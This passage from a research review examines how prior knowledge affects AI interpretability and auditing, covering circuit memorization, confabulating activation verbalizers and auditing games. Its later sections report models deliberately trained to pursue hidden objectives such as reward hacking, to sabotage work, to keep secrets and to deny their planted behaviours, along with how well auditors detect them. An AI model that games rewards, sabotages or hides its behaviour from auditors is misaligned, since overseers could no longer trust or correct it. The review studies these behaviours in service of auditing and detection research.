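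Claude did not recognize the entity-tracking circuit, but it outlined a process much like the published one, in which the network links each object to its box, stores the link, and retrieves the object when the box is mentioned again. Claude could not name any heads, and it guessed that retrieval happens in layers 8–11, whereas the published heads for this step are in layers 14–29. That error would not have hindered the agent, because the researchers told it which heads to study. General knowledge of how such circuits work can therefore be almost as useful as memorizing the answer.

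### Mixing noise into the results

To see whether Claude's descriptions of the indirect-object circuit came from memory or from the experiments, the researchers replaced each tool's output with a mixture:

noisy result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

The shuffled result contains the same numbers in random order, and α is the noise level. If Claude relied on memory alone, accuracy should hardly depend on α. In both systems, accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell sharply above it, so memory alone cannot explain their performance.

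The flat region below 0.7 could mean that Claude filled in from memory what the blurred results no longer showed, or that it recovered the true pattern despite the noise. To see how the second could happen, suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90, and the shuffle moves that number to a random word, "gravel".

| Noise level | "Mary" | "gravel" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
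| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

At a noise level of 0.7, "gravel" comes first, but "Mary" is still second, and only "Mary" appears in the sentence. With the next prompt, the shuffle raises a different random word, but the recipient's name is again near the top. An agent that had never heard of the circuit could notice this pattern.

Memory could still have influenced the ordinary runs despite the sharp fall above 0.7. Claude had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have dropped what it remembered once the results contradicted it.

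Haklay and colleagues established that Claude knew the answer, which few studies can do for human labelers. But every run used the same model, so their test varied the evidence without varying familiarity. To test whether the agent relies on the experiments or on memory, researchers could give it one head's results labeled with another head's number. A description that fitted the number instead of the results would suggest memory. Repeating the noise test on an unpublished circuit would also help, because memorization could not produce a flat region there.

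### When the published answer is doubtful

Comparing an agent with the experts also assumes that the experts were right. In the Pythia circuit, a paper had labeled head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from The Pile and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

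That is far more than chance, since most tokens have many others before them, so the label has some basis. The original researchers were also describing the head's role in one task, where the label may fit better than in general text. But "previous-token head" is at best a partial description. The judge would mark an agent right for remembering the label, but might mark an agent wrong for reporting what the head does on ordinary text.

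The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published explanation labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, and 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the examples. One head did so in 90% of the examples and another in only 2%.

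### Swapping components

The researchers propose an alternative test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's predictions. One set of weights in a head determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped each set separately and measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next token changed. They averaged the two changes to get the distance between the heads.

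A good grouping puts heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table shows average scores for the five tasks the researchers tested this way.

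| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups usually have the highest silhouette scores, though never very high ones. In the GPT-2 circuit that Claude could recite, its own groups scored well below the experts' on average, which is further evidence that it did not simply copy the experts' groups from memory. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed more with the experts' groupings.

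The swap test could reveal that a published grouping is wrong, but it cannot detect memorization, because a grouping gets the same score whether the agent recalled it or discovered it. The test also doesn't assess the agent's descriptions of the heads, so an agent could group them correctly and still misstate what they do. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Circuits that are harder to remember

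Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk of memorization by using different circuits, from 84 small networks trained to follow the steps of known programs such as counting or sorting. The correct role of each component therefore comes from the program instead of an expert's reading. They left out two indirect-object tasks because of Haklay and colleagues' findings.

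The researchers' agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another. It sees the list of five possible roles only after it has settled on a hypothesis, so the list cannot influence its investigation. The researchers ran the agent with four language models.

| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0–1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without error |
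|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents clearly learned something about the networks. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44% of the 163 components. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote faulty code or left a hypothesis unresolved.

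Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a published arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly. They acknowledge that recall remains a concern for circuits of this kind.

### Confirmation bias during an investigation

An agent that has never seen the answer can still be biased toward its first guess. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which investigates neurons in image networks. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a model that can read images, and it can find the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. On artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts 53% of the time.

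Rott Shaham and colleagues list confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few examples among MAIA's common mistakes, and report that human supervision is needed to catch them. For example, an agent that suspects a neuron detects bow ties might generate only pictures of bow ties, see the neuron respond each time, and never test whether it also responds to ribbons.

To limit the bias, MAIA can pass images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that doesn't have the earlier experiments in its context. The copy serves as a kind of blind rater, describing the highlighted part of each image or summarizing what several images have in common.

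The safeguard has gaps. MAIA still chooses the images, so a fresh copy that sees only bow ties will report bow ties. MAIA also decides when to ask for help, and the researchers observed that it asked when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complex. It seems least likely to ask when it is confident, which is when confirmation bias is more dangerous. The researchers tested MAIA with some of its other tools removed or replaced, but not without this safeguard, so they did not measure its benefit.

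Better evidence comes from AI judges that use tools to check another agent's work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave such judges a false note about the outcome, attributed to an authority. The judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had otherwise got right, even though they still collected decisive evidence against the note. Some reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for it or stopped looking once something seemed to confirm it. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

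This experiment varied prior information directly, unlike the study of Claude's memory, though its judges were not doing interpretability research. It also shows that an agent can gather the right evidence and still not act on it, so running many experiments does not guarantee an unbiased conclusion.

### Seeing patterns that are not there

Language models may also tend to find patterns that aren't there. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave three tasks adapted from psychology to nine models and to 100 people per task. One task listed 18 good and 8 bad actions by members of a large community, and 9 good and 4 bad actions by members of a small one. The proportions are identical, so neither community should seem better. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked someone from the small community 46% of the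 time, while the models did so only 15% of the time.

In a similar task about companies, the figures were 40% and 31%. In the third task, participants rated how strongly two events were connected when the evidence was ambiguous. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain", the models averaged 5.37 and the people 4.34. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

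The teammate result needs some caution, because preferring the large community can be reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how often a community behaves well can use a standard Bayesian estimate:

estimated share of good actions = (good + 1) / (total + 2)

This gives 19/28 (67.9%) for the large community and 10/15 (66.7%) for the small one. The difference is tiny, but a consistent chooser would pick the large community every time, so a control experiment is more convincing. When the large community had 16 good and 8 bad actions, the same estimate gave it 65.4%, slightly worse than the small community. The four models in this test still chose the small community only 22–35% of the time.

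The same tendency to readily connect frequent things could also affect how models label features, though Mai and colleagues did not test this. If a feature responds to nothing in particular but one topic happens to dominate its examples, a model may report that topic as the feature's meaning.

### Models that put activations into words

A newer approach trains a language model, called a verbalizer, to describe another model's activations in words. The verbalizer can draw on its own knowledge of the world when it does this. It can also often infer from the activations what text the other model was processing, and then answer from the text alone. An answer based on either source would reveal little about what the other model had done with the text.

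In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested activation verbalization with questions such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and so was the same Llama model when given only the text and the question. Access to the activations did not improve accuracy, so the benchmark could not show that the verbalizer was reading knowledge from them.

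The researchers then taught the target model facts about invented people. When the facts followed common associations between names and countries, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. With wholly made-up names and facts, accuracy was zero.

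They also did the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target model on the made-up facts. The verbalizer then gave the "correct" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the target model could not have learned it. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, the experiment comes close to varying familiarity directly, and it shows a verbalizer outputting information from its own training as if it came from the target model's activations. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly simple questions, so larger verbalizers may behave differently.

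Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report more positive results for verbalizers. After training on a wide range of tasks, their verbalizers matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. But Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that such models still give vague or invented answers, and that they are hard to evaluate because they can reconstruct the text.

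Researchers can tie a description more closely to the activation by checking whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer together with a second model that turns its description back into an activation. They gave the verbalizer a higher reward for a better reconstruction. Before this training, however, the verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries of the text, so it started out describing text.

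Some of the results are hard to explain by guessing from the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time the new line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had evidently captured something that Claude was using.

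But a good reconstruction doesn't make every claim in a description true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four publicly released verbalizers of this kind. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, for example, one verbalizer gave three other names. Unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, even as the descriptions got better at distinguishing similar sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A claim that is missing from the text could still be true of the model's internal state, but a wrong name is probably an error.

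In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed what the verbalizer learns at the start. When they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial description, further training soon removed it. When they instead made the initial descriptions false, 99.3% of the trained system's claims were implausible, yet it still explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version. One likely reason reconstruction stayed accurate is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The experiment used one small model, but it shows that what a verbalizer learns at the start can make far fewer of its claims plausible while barely affecting reconstruction.

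A comparison with someone who sees only the text is therefore essential. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked AI agents to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. In one case, a model misread a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use SAEs or one of two kinds of verbalizer. None of these tools improved the predictions. They revealed useful facts in some cases but misled the agents in others, and the reconstruction-trained verbalizer's descriptions almost never included the cause of the behavior. The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models with a planted flaw.

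## Finding planted flaws with and without a hint

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know the right answer and can control who else knows it. They can then measure how often investigators find the flaw and how much a hint helps. In one study of image networks, researchers told some participants about the possible flaws and told others nothing. It is one of the few experiments to vary prior knowledge directly.

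### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images. A spurious signal like this tag accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it.

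The researchers planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added each signal to the training images of only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if it then switched to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

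They tested saliency maps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, which the investigator defines with a set of example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's answer for a given test image.

Both TCAV and influence functions depend on what the investigator thinks to try. TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, the flawed and sound networks looked alike. With influence functions, the investigator has to start from a test image that contains the signal, then notice that the top-ranked training images contain it too.

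Saliency maps don't require a named concept. The researchers scored them by visual similarity, where 1 means identical, in three comparisons:

- Known signal: the flawed network's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal.
- Unknown signal: the flawed and sound networks' maps of images without the signal. High similarity means that nothing looks amiss.
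- False alarm: the two networks' maps of images with the signal. High similarity means that the map may blame the signal even when the network ignores it.

These are the results for two methods on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
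| Unknown signal (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag far better than they marked the blur. Guided Backpropagation did best on the known tag but also had the highest false-alarm score. This fits its behavior on random networks, where it outlined whatever was visible. A tag would therefore stand out whether or not the network used it.

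Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a signal nobody suspects. The second row of the table only partly supports this, because the gradient maps of the two networks did differ (they count a similarity of 0.37 as weak). But an engineer rarely has a copy of the network without the flaw to compare with, and two networks can produce different maps for harmless reasons. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

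### What the hint changed

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each of the networks, which identify dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about the possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no hint | Sound network, hint | Flawed network, no hint | Flawed network, hint |
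|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the hint and TCAV rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations work only when people know what to look for, if they work at all.

Another interpretation of the medians is that the hint made TCAV users more suspicious without making them better at telling the networks apart. With TCAV, the hint lowered the median ratings of both the flawed and the sound network by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same, as it did with saliency maps. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and could hide a real improvement. Explanations raised some doubt even without a hint, since people who saw a saliency map or TCAV results gave the flawed network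 a median rating of 3, while people who saw no explanation gave it a 4.

### Data that leave a network no choice

A network may ignore a planted signal if it can do its task without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this possibility by altering the dataset in two steps. First they kept each label with probability r and otherwise switched it to the other of two classes. Then they altered the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class. A network that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

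max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, nothing in the original photographs predicts the label, so a network that ignores the watermark can be at most 50% accurate. A network that reaches 95% must be using the watermark.

The researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, altering the images with a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct saliency map should then place nearly all its weight on the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. The best, SHAP, placed 69% of its weight there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can base its answer on either.

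The failure was even clearer in a test with beer reviews. The researchers assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network's accuracy was over 97%, so it had to be relying on these words. They made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the network's attention weight, which some researchers treat as a measure of importance.

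These are flaws in the measurement, since no person's expectations were involved, but they help explain why a hint is so valuable. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who already suspects a watermark doesn't need a saliency map, because they can compare the network's answers on the same images with and without the watermark, whereas someone with no suspicion has to rely on the map. The researchers therefore recommend that developers first try their method on a network that must use a known feature.

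### Blind audits of language models

The flaw planted in a language model can be a goal or a habit rather than a mark in an image. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a known problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective involving reward hacking, or earning high scores in training in ways its designers did not intend. Three of the four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

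People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore used AI agents, which can start fresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much like a person with confirmation bias. When the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain much of this gain. If each agent independently has a 13% chance, at least one of four will succeed with probability 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. The team had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

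Sheshadri and colleagues used many more targets. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to admit the behavior. They used four training methods for each behavior, which produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best of 12 other tools.

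Auditors in two other studies had a narrower question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) told a small auditing model what kind of secret another model was hiding: a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. With the best techniques, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender, though a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. The word was much harder to find when the model refused direct questions, since the hint that the secret was a word still left thousands of possibilities.

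*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested the method Anthropic uses to audit models before release. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models would sabotage the company's work. He correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models, which would happen once in 32 attempts if he had tossed a coin for each model. The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded incriminating behavior by the other two, but the summary of about 2,100 conversations omitted it. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

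| Study | Auditor | Question | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Human teams | What is the hidden objective? | 3 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic | AI agents | The same | 13% singly, 42% pooled |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | What is the planted behavior? | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Small language model | Does the model treat the user as male or female? | Over 90% |
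| Treutlein and colleagues | Researcher with an AI agent | Which of these five models are saboteurs? | 5 of 5 models |

Except for the human teams, auditors did better when the question was narrower. The studies also differ in their models, flaws and tools, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from the question. Bowman's task was also easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

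### Access to the training data

Having access to the training data is different from knowing the flaw in advance. A researcher with every training document still has to choose what to search for if they don't suspect a particular flaw, and may not need the documents if they already know it. Having the data also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Serena Booth, a co-author of the bird study, said in the MIT News article *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* that it is "impossible to understand our datasets that well", because a network can pick up on things people may not notice, such as an image's resolution.

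Access to the training data does seem to have helped in the reward-hacking game, but it was only part of the reason for the success. Anthropic says that interpretability tools and a tool that searches the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their agent the training data, but the three most successful tools prompted the target model in ways that could make it reproduce some of that data. In one case, the target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When one tool had the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, whereas it rarely found it with chat alone.

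How much such tools helped depended on what the training text contained. For the easier targets that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, a tool that had the target continue plain text raised the success rate from 40.2% to 86.6%. The gains were modest for targets that had learned from example conversations. Access to training data is probably most useful when the data includes text that describes the flaw, such as a document about a model's bias, and less useful when it is a set of tagged X-rays.

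### Right and wrong hints

None of these language-model audits gave a hint to some auditors and withheld it from others. Anthropic also built an agent that receives a description of a behavior and writes a test for it. These tests correctly separated models with and without the behavior in 88% of runs. The agent that had to discover a hidden goal succeeded 13% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare these rates directly, but the results suggest that testing for a flaw is much easier than thinking of it.

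Arithmetic also suggests how much a hint could help in *AuditBench*. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviors and named ten at random, without examining the model, would include the right one 71% of the time (10 in 14). That is better than the average for any of the tools.

Knowing the answer can also make a tool look more useful than it is. While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues judged the output by whether it was informative about the true behavior. Several tools that did well by this standard did not help an agent that had to find the behavior itself. One model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, and an SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That feature is an obvious clue to anyone who knows the flaw, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

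A wrong hint can lower an agent's success rate. In some runs the agent could read summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the target, which were mostly about dramatic situations such as opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Overall, the success rate was 30.9% with the summaries and 35.5% without them.

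Familiarity therefore helps most here when it suggests the right flaw and the investigator can test for it directly. It helps much less with finding a flaw that nobody expects, and may even lead the investigator to stop looking too soon.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs can help with this problem. They consider SAEs good at discovering concepts nobody has specified, but less good at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind.

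The evidence about known concepts is fairly strong. In one evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players, SAE features added nothing to a probe trained on the original activations. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the activations, which the probe can still use. In another evaluation, AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than SAE features for making a model talk about a chosen concept.

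Their main example of discovery is a study of news headlines. The researchers picked out SAE features that predicted how much attention a headline received, then used the features' labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature does less harm here because researchers can test the hypothesis afterwards. However, the same five people wrote both the headline study and the position paper, and they proposed the distinction after they knew the results.

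*AuditBench*, a newer test, produced less encouraging results. The agent had to discover an unknown behavior, and SAEs provided little benefit overall for any type of target. They did help with one target, which was biased against AI regulation. Features about government and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But three other tools raised that number to 14 or 15.

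This may be because each headline came with a measure of attention, which the researchers could use to pick the relevant features out of a large dictionary, whereas an auditor has no such measure and must decide which features look suspicious. The SAE also came from the ordinary Llama model, so it may have lacked features for some of the planted behaviors. Interpretability tools did help Anthropic's agent suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed by testing the model. SAEs can suggest ideas that an investigator would not have had, but the evidence that they are good at finding unknown concepts is so far weaker than the evidence that they work poorly on known ones.

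### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces that natural flaws may lack. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 such models with their originals. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

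An AI agent with this information, but no hint about the subject, was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, since all the training examples shared a subject, and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. Cywiński and colleagues had met the same problem in an early version of their study, where tools that read the model's activations were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, so they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

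The difficulty of finding a planted flaw depends partly on the training method used to plant it. *AuditBench* used four methods to plant the same 14 behaviors, and the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% for the hardest method to 51.3% for the easiest. Nobody knows which method best resembles the way flaws arise in ordinary training. Some natural flaws may be easier to find than any of these planted ones, because the model has never learned to deny them.

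Researchers also plant flaws they can describe in a sentence, because they have to judge whether an auditor's answer is right. A natural flaw may be spread over many small tendencies or involve a concept people have no word for.

Finally, players in an auditing game usually know there is something to find. Suppose an auditor flags 90% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. If three in five models are flawed, as in the sabotage test, a flagged model has an 87% chance of being flawed. If only one in a hundred is flawed, that chance drops to about 4%, even though the auditor is just as skilled.

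## Preregistered interpretability studies

Researchers who preregister an interpretability study write down, before they see the data, which result would count against their label for a feature. They have to decide this themselves because an ordinary feature, unlike the flaw in an auditing game, was not planted by someone who can tell them when they are wrong.

The plan should fix the hypothesis, the data, the measure, the pass mark and the rules for excluding data. Researchers can use anything left open to rescue a disappointing result. They might switch from simulation scores to detection scores, or decide that passages under 20 tokens were too short to count. Each change may be defensible, and they may believe they would have made it anyway.

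### What psychology learned

Psychologists took up preregistration after many of their published findings failed to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, reported its results in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, blames much of this crisis on flexible and often undisclosed choices about data and analysis, which can produce false positives without any dishonesty. Medicine had dealt with the same problem earlier by requiring researchers to register clinical trials.

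Vaccaro's own subject is behavioral experiments that use language models as participants. To show how much freedom these experiments give researchers, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate toward it. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported only one version could have claimed either result.

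Interpretability researchers have similar freedom. A team that can choose from four corpora, three scores, three labeling models and five random draws of passages has 180 ways to score the same feature.

Preregistration limits what researchers can do with their judgments after making them, but it doesn't stop a labeler from reading an ambiguous passage in favor of the label they expect. Blinding protects against that bias, but it could no longer help when the curve-detector team looked again at the images that had contradicted its hypothesis. A rule written in advance for such images could have helped.

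### A preregistration for one label

The hypothetical feature from the first section, which detects either legal text or formal style, shows how short a plan can be.

| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Label | "Legal text" |
| Rival label | "Formal style" |
| Data | 200 informal posts from a legal advice forum and 200 formal letters that have nothing to do with law, drawn at random from collections the team did not use for labeling |
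| Measure | The share of each group that activates the feature above 10% of its highest activation in the labeling corpus |
| Exclusions | Duplicates, texts under 50 tokens, and texts that two readers who cannot see the activations place in the wrong group; random draws replace them |
| Pass mark | The share is more than 50 percentage points higher for the posts than for the letters |
| Changes | The team dates and explains every change, and runs the test once |

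If L is the share of legal posts that activate the feature and F the share of formal letters, the difference d = L − F has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

d ± 1.96 × √(L(1 − L)/200 + F(1 − F)/200)

The label passes if the whole interval is above 0.5 and is refuted if the whole interval is below 0.5. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. The difference should be near 1 if "legal text" is the correct label and near −1 if "formal style" is.

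| Legal posts | Formal letters | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict on "legal text" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.72 | Passes |
| 70% | 22% | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 | Inconclusive |
| 60% | 55% | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Refuted |
| 10% | 85% | −0.75 | −0.81 to −0.69 | Refuted, and the rival fits |

In the third row, the feature responds to both kinds of text about equally, so neither label describes it. Without the plan, the team could have justified keeping the label by pointing out that most legal posts activate the feature. Someone who knows legal writing can suggest where to find informal legal text, and the random draw keeps that person from choosing texts that suit the label.

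### A prediction that failed in reverse

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) registered a prediction about the geometry of SAE features and found the opposite. Holonomy is the rotation that a set of reference directions picks up when carried around a closed loop in a curved space. For example, suppose an arrow moves over a globe from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without turning relative to the surface. It ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction, whereas on a flat table its direction would be unchanged.

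Richards measured holonomy, the rotation a vector undergoes when carried around a tiny loop, in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B and divided it by the loop's area. Richards measured lengths and angles by how much a change at layer 12 alters the output of layer 13, so the curvature comes from the model. Two directions define the plane of each loop. Richards predicted that holonomy would be larger when both directions were SAE features active at that point in activation space, because such planes should be richer in meaning.

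The test used 390 base points, each the activation at the 64th token of a different Wikipedia passage. At every base point, Richards compared three kinds of plane:

- an active plane, from the strongest usable pair of active features
- a mixed plane, from one active feature and one inactive feature
- a random plane, from two random directions

The activation may extend further into some planes than others, which could affect holonomy regardless of meaning. Richards therefore adjusted the planes to two shared sizes, giving 390 × 3 × 2 = 2,340 measurements.

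The frozen rules concerned the difference in log holonomy between active and mixed planes. Only an increase of at least 25%, a log difference of 0.223, would count as meaningful. A 95% interval entirely above this threshold would support the prediction, and one entirely below would falsify it. An interval that included the threshold would be inconclusive. If the planes were too different to compare, there would be no verdict.

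After adjustment for two possible confounders, the difference in log holonomy was −0.294 (interval −0.440 to −0.149), meaning the active planes had about 25% less holonomy (interval 14% to 36% less). A second prediction, that holonomy would rise with size, also failed. A third, that it would rise from random to mixed to active planes, could not be judged because the random planes overlapped too little in size with the others.

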